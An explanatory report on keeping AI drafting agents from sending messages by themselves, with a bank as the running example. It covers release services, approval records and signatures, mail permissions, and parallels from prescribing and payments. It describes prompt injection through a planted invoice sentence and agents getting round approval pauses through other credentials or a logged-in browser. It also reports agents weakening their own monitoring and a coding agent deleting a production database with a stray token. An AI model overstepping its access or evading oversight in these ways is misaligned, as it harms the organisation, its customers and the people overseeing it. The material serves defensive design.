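Assigning an output to a risk tier doesn't by itself stop it from being sent. If the classifier marks a credit refusal as top-tier, but the model that wrote it can also log in to the bank's mail account, only the model's own behaviour keeps the letter from leaving. The bank can avoid depending on that behaviour by giving the *credential* (a password, key or token that identifies a program and carries its permissions) for sending letters only to a separate program, the *release service*. A model that loses its instructions, or that an attacker manipulates, can then still write a harmful letter, but it can't send it.

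Security engineers call this privilege separation, and they used it long before language models. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) traces it to OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. Its developers split it into a part with broad powers and a more exposed part with few, so that an attacker who broke into the exposed part gained little. Fokou applies the same split to AI agents, requiring that one part reason about actions, another carry them out, and neither be able to do the other's job. Keeping reasoning out of the part that acts is useful because text hidden in a letter could manipulate a release service built on another language model, but it has no effect on a short program that only looks up whether an approval exists.

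### Building it for the bank

The bank starts by giving each program its own account. The *writer*, meaning the model and the software around it, can read the customer's file and add drafts to a database called the draft store. It can't edit a draft after submitting it, change the draft's tier or access the mail system. The classifier can read drafts and record their tiers. The approval screen, where employees log in under their own names, can record an approval. The release service can read the store and is the only program with credentials for the email provider and the printer.

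Each draft then passes through some or all of five states.

| State | What has happened | Who can move the draft on | Permitted next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafted | The writer has submitted a text and a recipient | Classifier | Tiered |
| Tiered | The classifier has recorded a tier | Release service | Released if the tier allows automatic release, otherwise held |
| Held | The draft is waiting for a person | Authorised approver | Approved |
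| Approved | An approver has recorded a decision on this draft | Release service | Released |
| Released | The release service has sent the draft | Nobody | None |

A held letter must be approved before it can be released. The database itself should reject any change of state that the table does not list. Then, if a programmer later adds a "send now" button to another screen, using it on an unapproved letter will produce an error instead of sending the letter.

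Edits could still let a draft bypass the table. When a reviewer wants different wording, they close the held draft, and the new version enters the store as a new draft. If the classifier labels that version routine, the release service will send it without approval. A rewritten draft should therefore get at least the tier of the draft it replaces, much as the Turkish hospital laboratory treats repeats of a held test. The bank should also match drafts by customer and case, because otherwise a writer could present a rejected letter as an unrelated new one and get another chance at a low tier.

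The release check itself is short:

```
release(draft_id):
    draft = read draft_id from the draft store

    if draft.state == "tiered" and draft.tier != "automatic":
        set draft.state = "held"
        stop

    allowed = (draft.state == "tiered" and draft.tier == "automatic")
              or (draft.state == "approved" and approval_matches(draft))

    if not allowed, or if any step above failed:
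        alert staff
        stop

    log "about to send", draft_id
    send(draft.text, draft.recipient, reference = draft_id)
    set draft.state = "released"
```

The function `approval_matches` confirms that the approval covers this exact text and recipient. A draft with no tier is held because it isn't marked "automatic". The code therefore *fails closed*, meaning it blocks release when a check is missing, broken or undecided. A programmer might easily write the opposite test, "stop if the draft is held, otherwise send". That version would work in ordinary use, but it would send any draft whose state nobody had anticipated.

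The last three lines deal with crashes. If the service stops after the email provider has accepted a letter but before the store shows it as released, a restart could send the letter again. A duplicate letter is only embarrassing, but the same fault in a payment system would pay someone twice. Jarmak's *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the usual remedy, in which the program first records what it is about to do, with an identifier, and uses the same identifier on any retry so that the receiving system can recognise the repeat. With some mail systems, the outcome can still be unclear. OpenWork Labs' *Send an existing Outlook draft after explicit user confirmation*, the documentation for one tool, includes an error reply that gives the outcome as "unknown" and does not allow a retry, so an employee has to look in the sent folder.

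### Four places for the gate

In this design, the gate is in the sending system. An organisation can also put it in the prompt, the agent's own software, or a gateway between the agent and its tools.

| Where the gate stands | What an ordinary error could still do | What a manipulated model could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Release a letter because the model lost or misread the rule | Send anything that its credentials allow |
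| The agent's own software | Release a letter through a new tool that a developer forgot to mark as needing approval | Find another tool or credential that reaches the same mailbox |
| Gateway between agent and tools | Release a letter because an administrator wrote too broad a rule | Use any route that does not pass through the gateway |
| Sending system | Release a letter with the wrong tier, or through a bug in the release service | Submit a misleading draft that the classifier or a reviewer may pass |

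A rule in the prompt is weak against attackers because the model processes the bank's instructions and everyone else's text the same way. In a *prompt injection*, someone plants a command in an email or document, and the model follows it. Fokou relays a report that one sentence in a supplier's invoice caused a large company's AI assistant to forward its client database to an outside server. Better training makes this rarer, and a clear prompt still reduces how often a model attempts something it shouldn't. But if the model can send messages and follows a planted command to send one, the prompt can't stop it from going out.

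Many organisations nevertheless rely on written rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Fourteen let users write policies, usually in plain language, which the agent itself interprets. The paper calls this "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave". Sixteen let users limit what the agent can reach, such as particular folders or networks, and 15 ask for approval while the agent is running. That is an average of just over two of the three methods per system.

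### Approval inside the agent's software

According to Holloran's *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (2026), every framework for building agents can now ask for approval during a run, and a developer can switch this on for a tool with a one-line setting. Ordinary code then holds each use of the tool until a person agrees, as in Ably's tutorial. Holloran argues that pausing is the easy part, and that the protection depends on the approval screen, the policy behind it and what happens when the agent resumes.

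Holloran also separates approval from authorisation. Approval records that someone agreed to an action, whereas authorisation determines whether the program can perform it. If the software of the bank's agent holds the mail credential throughout, pausing for approval controls only one way of using it. The agent might be able to run commands on its computer, read the credential from a file and send the letter without using the tool that pauses.

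A confirmation in OpenWork Labs' tool doesn't guarantee that a person approved the email. To send an Outlook draft, a program includes the field "confirmSend: true" in its request. The field is useful to an honest developer, who will set it only after the user has pressed a button. But any program with the key can set it, so an agent with the key could confirm its own email.

Approval pauses also tend to weaken with use. Wang and colleagues note that a single request to reorganise some code can produce dozens of permission prompts, and that users respond by choosing "always allow". Each such choice lets the agent do more without asking, and the products offer no systematic way to restrict it again. They also found no product that used a model to judge whether an action matched the user's intent. That finding has dated quickly, since Claude Code's auto mode now does something very close to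 this.

OpenAI's Dots combine strong and weak versions of the pause. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* that a Dot makes purchases with a token that stands in for the card, never sees the card, and needs a Face ID check each time. A Dot runs on a computer in the cloud and can't present its owner's face to a phone. If the wallet refuses to pay without the check, this is a structural control that would hold even against a Dot that an attacker had taken over.

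Email has no equivalent of the face check, so one user's Dot may ask before every message while another's never does. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) quotes OpenAI's example of a Dot that noticed a forgotten invoice, prepared it and sent it once the user approved. It also quotes OpenAI as saying that Dots look for useful work in the background with read-only tools. This division is sensible because a Dot can discover the missing invoice in the background without being able to send it. According to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI introduces workspace agents* (2026), an organisation can set permissions for sensitive actions, such as sending external emails, in OpenAI's *workspace agents*, which a team shares. An employer can therefore decide once for everyone whether an agent must ask before sending.

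### A gateway with rules in Cedar

A gateway is a separate program that receives the agent's requests to use tools and passes on only the permitted ones. AWS made one available to all its customers in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Security staff write the rules and can change them without touching the agent's code. They can also write a rule in ordinary English, which AWS's software converts into Cedar, a language for stating who may do what. Someone who understands Cedar should read the result, because the gateway will enforce the rule even if it was mistranslated.

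Cedar rules either permit an action or forbid it. If no rule matches a request, the answer is no, and a single matching "forbid" overrides any number of "permits". In one of AWS's examples, a refund agent may process a refund only if the amount is below $500. In simplified form, the bank's rules for its writer might be:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"letter-writer",
        action == Action::"submit_draft", resource);

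forbid (principal == Agent::"letter-writer",
        action == Action::"send_message", resource);
```

The second rule protects the bank from a later mistake. Cedar would deny the request even without it, but if an administrator writes a broad rule permitting every agent to use the messaging tools, the "forbid" still stops the letter-writer from sending.

AWS recommends encoding risk tiers as Cedar rules so that the gateway applies them before an agent can act. This works well for refunds, because the amount is a separate field that a rule can compare with a limit. It works badly for letters, because Cedar, like any fixed rule, can't assess the risk in a letter's wording. The gateway would have to act on the tier that the classifier recorded.

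Cedar also cannot return a decision that means "ask a person first". Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, propose a policy system that returns a decision and a set of obligations, which may include human approval. The proposal comes from employees of an AI software company, SuperAgentX AI, and would suit an organisation that wants one set of rules for many agents. The bank can manage with a yes or no, because the writer may never send, and the release service, which may, makes its request only after it has found an approval.

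A gateway can also run without blocking anything. AWS provides a log-only mode for testing, in which the gateway records the decisions it would have made. If the bank tested its rules in this mode and forgot to switch to enforcement, the gateway would log unapproved letters but still let them go out. Jarmak similarly distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the action remains possible, from an effective gate, which ties the reviewer's decision to the point where the action happens.

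AWS describes the gateway as a checkpoint that "the LLM can't circumvent", and specifies that enforcement covers the tool traffic routed through it. The claim is true of that traffic, but an agent with a command line, an open internet connection and an exposed password can act without using the gateway.

### The gate in the sending system

When the gate is in the sending system, a route around it is useless without a working credential. A manipulated writer can try the email provider directly, but the provider will reject the attempt. The writer's remaining option is to submit a draft that looks routine to the classifier or that a hurried reviewer will approve.

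Fokou tested a related design by assuming that the model would misbehave. The test left the model out and sent harmful requests directly to the component that carries out actions. The default settings blocked 98.9% of 280 such requests, letting about three through, and blocked no harmless requests. The strictest settings blocked all the harmful requests. The method is good because the result does not depend on how well any particular model behaves. The numbers deserve more caution because Fokou designed both the system and the attacks. Fokou's component also had to judge whether a request was dangerous, which is harder than checking whether an approval exists, as the bank's release service does.

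The gate offers no protection if the agent can change it, so the agent must not have access to the gate's settings. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. At a bank, the agent most likely to gain this access is a coding agent that maintains internal software. If it can edit the release service's code and install the new version, it effectively holds the sending credential, so a person should approve every change to that code.

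Permissions that let a program grant other permissions need the same care. Microsoft warns that one permission for managing other programs' access would let a program grant itself additional privileges. An agent that couldn't send mail but held this permission, perhaps to help the IT department set up accounts, could give itself the ability to send.

### A deleted database

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental businesses. Its founder, Crane, published a detailed account the next day, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a test environment when it found a credential mismatch, which it tried to fix by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted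 PocketOS's data.

The agent needed a token to do this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, without realising that it could also delete data. The agent sent Railway a single request. Nine seconds later, the database and the backups kept on the same volume were gone.

PocketOS had given the agent written rules. When asked to explain itself, the agent quoted one that prohibited destructive commands in git, a program that tracks changes to code, unless the user requested them. This reply is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because models' accounts of their own reasoning are often unreliable, though Crane treats it as a confession. The agent may have broken the rule, or the rule may not have covered the case, since deleting a storage volume is not a git command. Either possibility should worry anyone who relies on written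 rules, and Crane concludes that "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing".

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens all carried unlimited power. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab wrote that narrower ones existed, including tokens for a single project or environment, but conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. A token for the test environment alone would have prevented this deletion. But the three kinds of token Abdelwahab describes differ in which projects they can access, not in what they can do there, so Crane still had a point in asking for one that could only manage web addresses.

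Crane first believed that three months of bookings were lost, and spent Saturday helping customers rebuild them from payment records and calendars. Railway had restored everything from separate disaster backups by Sunday, according to Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, published by ABC News. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an old part of the system that lacked delayed deletion. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their minds. Railway has now extended the delay to deletion requests from programs.

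This is a single incident, and the first account came from an angry customer, but the company he blamed confirmed that the token allowed the deletion and that nothing else blocked it. The bank should therefore look for stray credentials. Even if its writer has no permission to send, an old script on the same computer might contain a mail password from 2023. The release service should run on a different machine, and the writer should not be able to read any file that contains a working key.

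### What a mail permission really allows

How easily an organisation can withhold the power to send depends on its email provider. Microsoft uses separate permissions for drafting and sending. In Microsoft Graph, the interface through which programs use Microsoft 365, the Mail.ReadWrite permission lets a program create, read, change and delete email, but Microsoft's documentation says it "Does not include permission to send mail". A program can create a draft with this permission alone, but it needs another, Mail.Send, to send it, according to Microsoft's *message send*. If a program has only Mail.ReadWrite, Microsoft's servers will reject every attempt it makes to send.

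Google's list of Gmail permissions includes none for drafting alone. Google describes gmail.compose, its permission for composing mail, as "Manage drafts and send emails", and the broader gmail.modify also allows sending. Any agent that can save a draft through Gmail's API can therefore also send it, regardless of the instructions in its prompt or the claims on its product page.

This matters because drafting emails for a person to send is a popular use of agents. OpenAI's sales team, for example, has an agent that researches potential customers and drafts follow-up emails in the salesperson's inbox, where the salesperson presumably reads and sends them. With a Microsoft inbox, the organisation can have Microsoft block the agent from sending emails itself. With Gmail, the organisation can trust the agent's software not to send them, or put a small program of its own between the agent and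 Gmail. The program would hold the Google token and offer the model a single function, "save draft". The organisation could also keep drafts out of Gmail until someone has approved them.

Both companies offer a permission to send without reading the mailbox. This suits the release service, which has no reason to read customers' emails, and it means a fault in the service would not expose them.

The bank should keep drafts in its own store rather than in the Outlook drafts folder. The writer can't send from that folder, but the Mail.ReadWrite permission would let it change a draft after an employee had approved it. If the release service then sent whatever was in the folder, the customer might receive a different letter from the one the employee approved. It is safer for the release service to take the approved text from the bank's store and send it as a new message, which Microsoft allows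 in a single step.

Other Microsoft permissions need attention too. A program that runs without a signed-in user and has Mail.ReadWrite can delete mail from every mailbox in the bank, unless an administrator restricts it to particular ones. According to Microsoft's list, a program acting for a signed-in employee can receive Mail.Send without an administrator's consent. So an employee who installs an email assistant might give it the power to send that the bank withheld from its own writer, unless the bank has stopped employees from giving that consent themselves. Permission to change mailbox settings does not include sending, but it can be enough to create a rule that forwards incoming mail to someone else.

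### Closing the other exits

Email is only the most obvious way out. A customer can receive an unapproved promise through any of these:

- *Chat.* The bank's app and its text-message provider usually have their own credentials. The release service should hold them all.
- *Calendar invitations.* An invitation carries a free-text description, and the calendar system emails it to the guest. An agent that can only "book appointments" can still write "your payments are on hold until March" in that box.
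- *Shared documents.* If a customer has access to a document, changing the text changes what the customer sees. Adding a comment may also trigger an automatic email.
- *Web forms.* An agent can type a message into another organisation's contact page, such as an ombudsman's or a credit agency's, and submit it without using the bank's mail system at all.
- *A browser that the agent controls.* If an employee has logged in to webmail in that browser, the agent can press "send" with the employee's full powers. The careful division between Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send does not help here, because the website treats the agent as the employee.

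The browser is the hardest to control because it can reach most of the others. A Dot has its own cloud computer and browser, and according to Reynar it can connect to more than 4,000 apps. A bank couldn't review the permissions of that many apps individually, so it should start with none and add the few that the writer needs.

Even reading a web page can leak information, because the program sends the page's address to the site that hosts it, and an attacker can trick a model into including a customer's account number in that address. Fokou cites Simon Willison's warning about agents that combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to make outside requests. A credit-refusal writer needs the private data and will probably see some untrusted content, such as the customer's own messages, but it does not need to make outside requests. The bank can therefore block all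 network connections from the computer it runs on except those to the model, the customer records and the draft store, which closes all the listed routes and any others that nobody thought of.

### Is the separation worth the cost?

Developers object that these controls are expensive and defeat the purpose of automation. Fokou favours separation but acknowledges that an agent loses much of the value of its autonomy if it needs constant human oversight. Wang and colleagues describe how current products trade safety against convenience. OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs in a container with no network access, which is safe but gets in the way, while the coding tool Aider has no such barrier, which makes it convenient but prone to accidents.

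Separating drafting from sending adds very little delay. The release check is a few database lookups that take a fraction of a second, and the bank's routine messages pass through it with no person involved. The tiers, not the separation, determine how many messages wait for a person to review them. An outage is more serious, because every message now depends on one service. If the bank sends its 10,000 messages over ten hours and the release service fails for an hour, about 1,000 messages will be late. A delay is acceptable for most of them but not for fraud alerts, so the bank needs a spare copy of the service.

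Cost is a stronger objection. Suppose the release service costs $300,000 to build. On the invented figures used earlier, each review of a high-consequence message is worth $435 after paying the reviewer. If the bank instead relied on the model to ask for confirmation, and it did so as dependably as OpenAI's early agent Operator, about 40 such messages a day would skip review. The release service would then pay for itself in less than three weeks. A current model would probably do far better. If only one high-consequence message in 1,000 skipped review, the bank would lose about $218 a day, and the release service would take nearly four years to pay for itself.

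If everyday slips were the only risk, a bank with a reliable model could reasonably hesitate to separate drafting from sending. The better argument for separation is that the worst failures come in batches. An attacker who finds a sentence that manipulates the model can use it in hundreds of messages in an afternoon, and if the model loses an instruction, every letter it writes may be affected until somebody notices. An average of one faulty, unreviewed letter every two days could easily mean none for a year and then 180 in a morning.

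Separating drafting from sending slows some work. An agent that arranges a plumber's visit for an insurer has to exchange several messages, and if each one waits two hours for approval, a ten-minute exchange takes a day. The insurer could let the release service send these messages automatically when they go to a plumber on an approved list and use a template with fields for the date and address. Any message promising to pay for the repair would still need approval. The agent never needs its own mail credential, so a manipulated agent could at worst book a visit at the wrong time.

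A small organisation can get much of the protection without building anything. A five-person firm on Microsoft 365 can give its drafting agent the Mail.ReadWrite permission but not Mail.Send, and have staff read each draft in Outlook before sending it. The agent then couldn't send an email by itself, as long as it had no access to a browser in which someone was logged in. The firm would have no separate record of approvals, and staff could still click "send" out of habit without reading the draft. A firm on Gmail would have to keep the agent out of the mailbox altogether and paste its drafts in by hand.

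## Tying an approval to the exact output and the person who gave it

The release service sends a held letter only if it finds an approval. The simplest approval is a flag, a yes-or-no field in the draft store that changes to "yes" when an employee clicks a button. The flag shows that somebody approved draft 48213, but not what the draft contained at the time.

The writer can't edit a submitted draft, but the letter can still change between approval and sending. An administrator may correct a typo directly in the database. The store may hold only a link to an attached leaflet, and another department may replace the linked file. If the service looks up the customer's email address just before sending, a change to the customer's record redirects a letter approved for the old address.

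Many tools for building AI agents have this weakness. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten of them and could measure in eight whether only the approved action could run. Three passed, one passed in part, and the other four allowed the action to change after approval. In the paper's assessment, none of the ten produced a record that an outsider could verify, because they stored approvals as unsigned flags. These results apply to default settings, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps.

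### Hashes and signatures

A *cryptographic hash* is a short fingerprint of a text or file. The same content always gives the same hash, and any change gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 64-character hash. For "hello" it begins 2cf24dba, and for "Hello" it begins 185f8db3. Cryptographers designed SHA-256 so that nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. The bank can therefore store a letter's hash at approval, recalculate it just before sending, and refuse to send the letter if the two differ.

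Hashes are just as sensitive to differences that don't matter. If two programs list the same fields in different orders, they get different hashes, and the release service will reject a valid approval. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for controlling AI agents, avoids this by sorting the field names before hashing.

A hash doesn't show who made it. Anyone who can change both the letter and the stored hash can make them match again. A *digital signature* prevents this by using two linked keys. The approver's private key stays secret, and the bank can give the public key to anyone. Software signs the approval record with the private key. Anyone with the public key can check that this private key signed this exact record, but can't use the public key to sign another. If somebody later changes the record, the check fails.

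A simpler method uses one shared secret both to make and to check approvals. It still detects altered letters, but anyone who can check an approval can also forge one, so the record would be weak evidence in a dispute over who approved a letter.

### What the record contains

The record below is for the letter that refuses a customer a higher credit-card limit. The hashes are invented and shortened.

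| Field | Entry | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | 48213 | Using the approval for a different letter |
| Hash of the text | 9f3c… | Edits after approval |
| Hash of each attachment | 71be… (complaints leaflet) | A replaced file |
| Recipient | The customer's name and email address | Sending the letter to someone else |
| Tier | Top | Approval by someone with authority only for lower tiers |
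| Approver | Employee 2207 | Approvals that nobody answers for |
| Time of approval | 10:04 | Disputes about what the approver could have known |
| Expiry | 10:19 | Sending a letter after the facts have changed |
| One-time number | A long random number | Using the same approval twice |

The approver's signature covers all nine fields. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a lecture on agents that run unattended, describes a similar record that also expires after 15 minutes. That limit is sensible when the action follows immediately. A bank whose mail system often runs late might allow two hours, but a long expiry is risky because the credit team may change its decision before an approved refusal is sent.

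The lecture also recommends rechecking, just before acting, the facts the approver relied on. In the bank example, the bank would confirm that the credit team's decision is still a refusal. This check would catch a reversal made five minutes after approval, which the expiry time would miss.

The bank also has to protect the records. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, each log entry includes a hash that depends on the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. A bank that controlled the whole log could still rebuild the chain from the altered entry onwards. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes storing such hashes outside the organisation, so that the organisation can't rewrite them.

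### One release and four refusals

Employee 2207 approves the letter at 10:04. The release service then runs the function `approval_matches`:

```
approval_matches(draft):
    record = find the approval for draft.id

    require the signature on record fits the approver's public key
    require record.approver may approve this tier
    require record.approver != draft.requester

    require hash(draft.text) == record.text_hash
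    require hash(each attachment) == record.attachment_hashes
    require draft.recipient == record.recipient
    require draft.tier == record.tier

    require now < record.expiry
    require mark_as_used(record.number)    # works only once
```

If any "require" line fails, the service sends nothing and alerts staff. At 10:05 every line passes, and the letter goes out. The service must send the same copy of the text and leaflet that it just hashed. If it reopened the leaflet from the link, it could send a file that someone had replaced after the hash was computed.

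If something had changed between approval and release, the service would have refused. These are four ways that could happen:

| What happens after 10:04 | Check that fails | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| At 10:07, before the letter goes, a colleague changes "your income" to "your recent income" | Hash of the text | Submit the new wording as a new draft for review |
| At 10:08, before the letter goes, someone corrects the customer's email address | Recipient | Confirm the address and approve the letter again |
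| The mail system is down until 10:31 | Expiry | Check that the refusal still stands and approve the letter again |
| The letter goes at 10:05, but at 10:12 a technician restores an old backup in which it is still waiting | One-time number | Confirm that the customer has the letter and close the draft |

A signature alone would not stop the second copy in the last case, because it stays valid however often someone presents it. The system in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) therefore keeps a separate list of used numbers at the gateway. The bank should exclude this list from the draft store's backups, or restoring the store would erase the evidence that the letter was sent. If the bank runs a spare copy of the release service, both copies must use the same list.

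The number check comes last so a letter that fails for another reason doesn't use up its approval. If the service crashes after marking the number as used but before sending the letter, it will refuse the letter when it restarts, and an employee has to find out whether the letter was sent.

The hash check will annoy people, because correcting a comma cancels an approval just as changing the decision does. Exempting small edits would be risky, because adding "not" to a sentence is also a small edit. The bank would do better to show the approver the old and new versions with the changes marked, so that approving a corrected comma takes seconds instead of six minutes.

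### Proving that a person approved

A valid signature proves that somebody or something used employee 2207's private key. If the key is stored on an office computer and stays unlocked all day after one morning login, a colleague could use it during the employee's coffee break, and so could an AI agent that controls the browser.

The approver should therefore authenticate again for each approval, for example with a fingerprint. At three seconds each, this would take 25 minutes a day for all 500 letters, compared with 50 hours spent reading them.

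The agent must also be unable to use the approver's credentials. Kodathala and colleagues argue that an approval protects an action only if someone who takes over the agent still can't produce it. In their design, the private key is a *passkey* on the approver's phone, which the owner unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. The phone signs a value derived from the exact action, and a gateway outside the agent's reach carries out only the stored version of that action. The computation adds a few milliseconds.

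In the simulated tests, the separate phone gave no measurable advantage over a confirmation that trusted software displayed on the agent's own computer. But that simpler arrangement produces no signature and fails if an attacker takes over the computer, so the phone seems worth the small extra effort for 500 high-consequence letters a day.

The display should show the stored letter and recipient, because an approver who sees only a summary can't notice a wrong recipient if the summary leaves it out. Any summary by the model should be clearly marked as such. Kodathala and colleagues compared two kinds of display, using 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they saw the agent's own description of an action, and 98% when they saw a card that separate software had made from the action itself. With the card, they also refused 16% of harmless but similar actions,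 mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so these figures don't predict how well a bank employee would do.

A computer-checked proof shows that the design ties each approval to one action and lets it be used only once. The proof rests partly on three assumptions: the approval page shows what the phone is signing, only the owner can register the phone, and the approver decides from the trusted part of the card. The bank can enforce the first two through good engineering, but the third depends on the approver's attention.

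Finally, the approver should not be the person who requested the output. Someone who has just asked for a letter usually believes it is right and wants it sent. For the credit refusal, the bank should also exclude the credit officer who made the decision. Software can enforce this by comparing login names, as the third check in the code does. A business with one employee can't separate the roles, so its records should at least show that the same person requested and approved the output.

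### Prescriptions for controlled drugs

American doctors have worked under rules like these since 2010, when the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) set conditions for electronic prescriptions of controlled drugs such as opioid painkillers. A nurse or other assistant may enter the prescription, but only the prescriber may sign it. The rules, in eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions*, the section of the online federal code on the subject, set out the signing step by step:

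1. The software displays the patient's full name, the drug, its strength and form, the quantity, the directions for use and the other required details.
2. The prescriber marks the prescription as ready to sign. If anyone then changes a required detail, the prescriber has to review it again.
3. While the details remain on the screen, the prescriber authenticates with two of three things: something they know, such as a password; something they are, such as a fingerprint; or a separate device.
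4. The software signs and stores the record. Any later change to the required information cancels the prescription.
5. The software sends the prescription to the pharmacy. It must not send one that the prescriber hasn't signed.

The software also must not send a prescription that it has already printed, so the patient can't use both the paper and the electronic version. This serves the same purpose as the one-time number. If any required function was switched off at the time of signing, the prescription isn't valid, so a clinic can't get around a check by disabling it.

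DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* (2023) explains that signing credentials may go only to people whose identity has been confirmed. Giving a prescriber access to the signing function takes two people, and in a private practice the second must be a registered prescriber. A prescriber who lets someone else use the password or device may lose the right to prescribe these drugs. A bank needs the same rule against sharing, because an approver who gives an AI assistant their password and device removes the separation between drafting and approval.

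The prescriber also gets a monthly log of the prescriptions issued in their name. If they discover one they didn't sign, they must report it within one business day. The bank could easily do something similar by sending each approver a list of the letters approved in their name. Someone with a stolen credential can create approval records that look perfect, but the credential's owner may notice 30 approvals dated during their holiday.

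These prescriptions usually carry a weaker signature than the one in Kodathala and colleagues' design. The software normally signs with its own key after the prescriber has authenticated, although a prescriber with a suitable digital certificate may use a personal key. An outsider checking the signature therefore has to trust the software's record that the prescriber was present. Outside audits and certification make that trust more reasonable for prescribing software than for a system a bank has built for itself.

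Prescribers may sign several prescriptions with one authentication, but only if all are for the same patient and the prescriber has marked each one as ready with its details displayed. The bank could allow the same for several letters to one customer, but it should not let someone tick forty customers' letters and authenticate once.

### Payments: one enters, another authorises

When someone in the EU pays online, the bank often asks for confirmation on a phone. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (European Commission, 2018) requires that the payer be made aware of the amount and the payee, and that the resulting code work only once and only for that payment. Changing the amount or the payee invalidates the code. Banks call this *dynamic linking*. These rules may change because the EU is replacing the law behind them. The Council adopted its position on the new payment rules on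 29 October 2026, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026).

Dynamic linking protects fewer details when the payer confirms a batch. The code must then match only the total amount and the list of payees, so it would still be valid if someone swapped the amounts for two payees. Hashing the full list of payments would detect the swap.

US federal agencies need two people to request payments through the Treasury's Secure Payment System. A data entry operator creates a payment schedule, and a certifying officer examines and certifies it before it goes to the Treasury's payment service. The U.S. Treasury's *Requirements For Scheduling Payments Disbursed By The Bureau Of The Fiscal Service* does not allow one person to hold both roles. Each has personal signing credentials, and both appointments lapse after a year unless the agency renews them. Renewal requires a training course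 that ends with an exam. Officials who can appoint certifying officers may not appoint themselves, except for the head of an agency.

If a bank replaces the data entry operator with an AI model, a person carries out only one of the two steps. Under the Treasury's arrangement, a fraudulent payment normally requires two dishonest people, or one who deceives the other. With a model doing the first step, one dishonest approver who can also influence the model's instructions may be enough. For large payments, the bank should have two people approve what the model prepares.

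### When a second approval adds nothing

Two-person approval means the release service needs two valid records from different people for the same hash. The software can check that the records come from different people, but not that each person examined the letter.

On the figures used earlier for top-tier letters (a 3% error rate and $25,000 per error), one reviewer misses 40% of errors, while two independent reviewers miss 16%. The second review saves $180 per letter and costs $15. It would still break even if it caught only 5% of the errors the first reviewer missed, which matters because those errors are probably harder to catch. But if the second reviewer simply agrees with the first, the bank spends $7,500 a day on the 500 letters without catching any more errors.

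Hospitals face this problem too, because many require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, report that nurses carried out the required double checks for between about half and almost all doses, depending on the setting. The checks ranged from independent ones to "primed" ones, in which the second nurse mainly confirms what the first has done. A record of a second check therefore doesn't prove that anyone checked independently. The evidence that double-checking reduces errors is also limited. An earlier review that Zhao and colleagues cite found only three good-quality studies, and only one of them linked double-checking to fewer errors.

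Staff may have understandable reasons for not repeating a check properly. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study of children's wards, a nurse said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". The hospital required two signatures, and the researchers called the resulting process "performative at best".

Extra approvers have failed to catch large errors at Citigroup at least twice. In April 2024, the bank credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. A payments employee and the official assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third employee caught it 90 minutes after the transaction posted because the bank's account balances looked wrong (Fortune, 2025). The third check worked because it used different information. No money left the bank, and Citigroup said it could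 not have made a payment of that size (Fortune, 2025).

In an earlier and worse case, in August 2020, Citibank meant to pay about $8 million in interest to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon but sent them nearly $900 million. Three people had approved the transaction, and all three misunderstood which boxes on the screen would keep the loan principal from going out. A fourth approver with the same training and the same screen would probably have approved it too. Some lenders refused to return the money, and a court initially sided with them, but an appeals court reversed that ruling in September 2022, as Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) recounts.

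To keep the second check independent, the bank should hide the first reviewer's decision and name. Hiding the name helps because junior staff may hesitate to contradict a senior colleague. The second reviewer could start from the customer's file and enter the amount, the decision and the main reason before seeing the draft letter. Software would then compare these entries with the draft. This takes longer than just clicking to approve, so the bank should plan staff time for it. The bank should also give the two reviewers different AI tools, or none, because they may repeat the same mistake if they rely on the same model's summary.

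### Approving limits in advance

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells data-privacy infrastructure, uses an AI agent for its own monthly payroll. According to IMDA, the human resources director signs a digital credential before each payroll cycle. The credential sets out which employee records the agent may use, the official contribution rates, the rules for expense claims and the maximum for the combined bank transfer, which is total base salaries plus a margin. Protected hardware checks every action against these limits, blocks anything outside them and logs the attempt. Salaries and bank account numbers stay inside the hardware, so the agent never receives them.

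The director approves one set of limits instead of every expense claim and salary, so the agent can finish the payroll without waiting for anyone. The limits also cap the loss even if an attacker takes over the agent, as long as the hardware works and the credential is correct. A new credential for each payroll cycle is much safer than a permanent permission, because last month's limits can't authorise this month's transfer.

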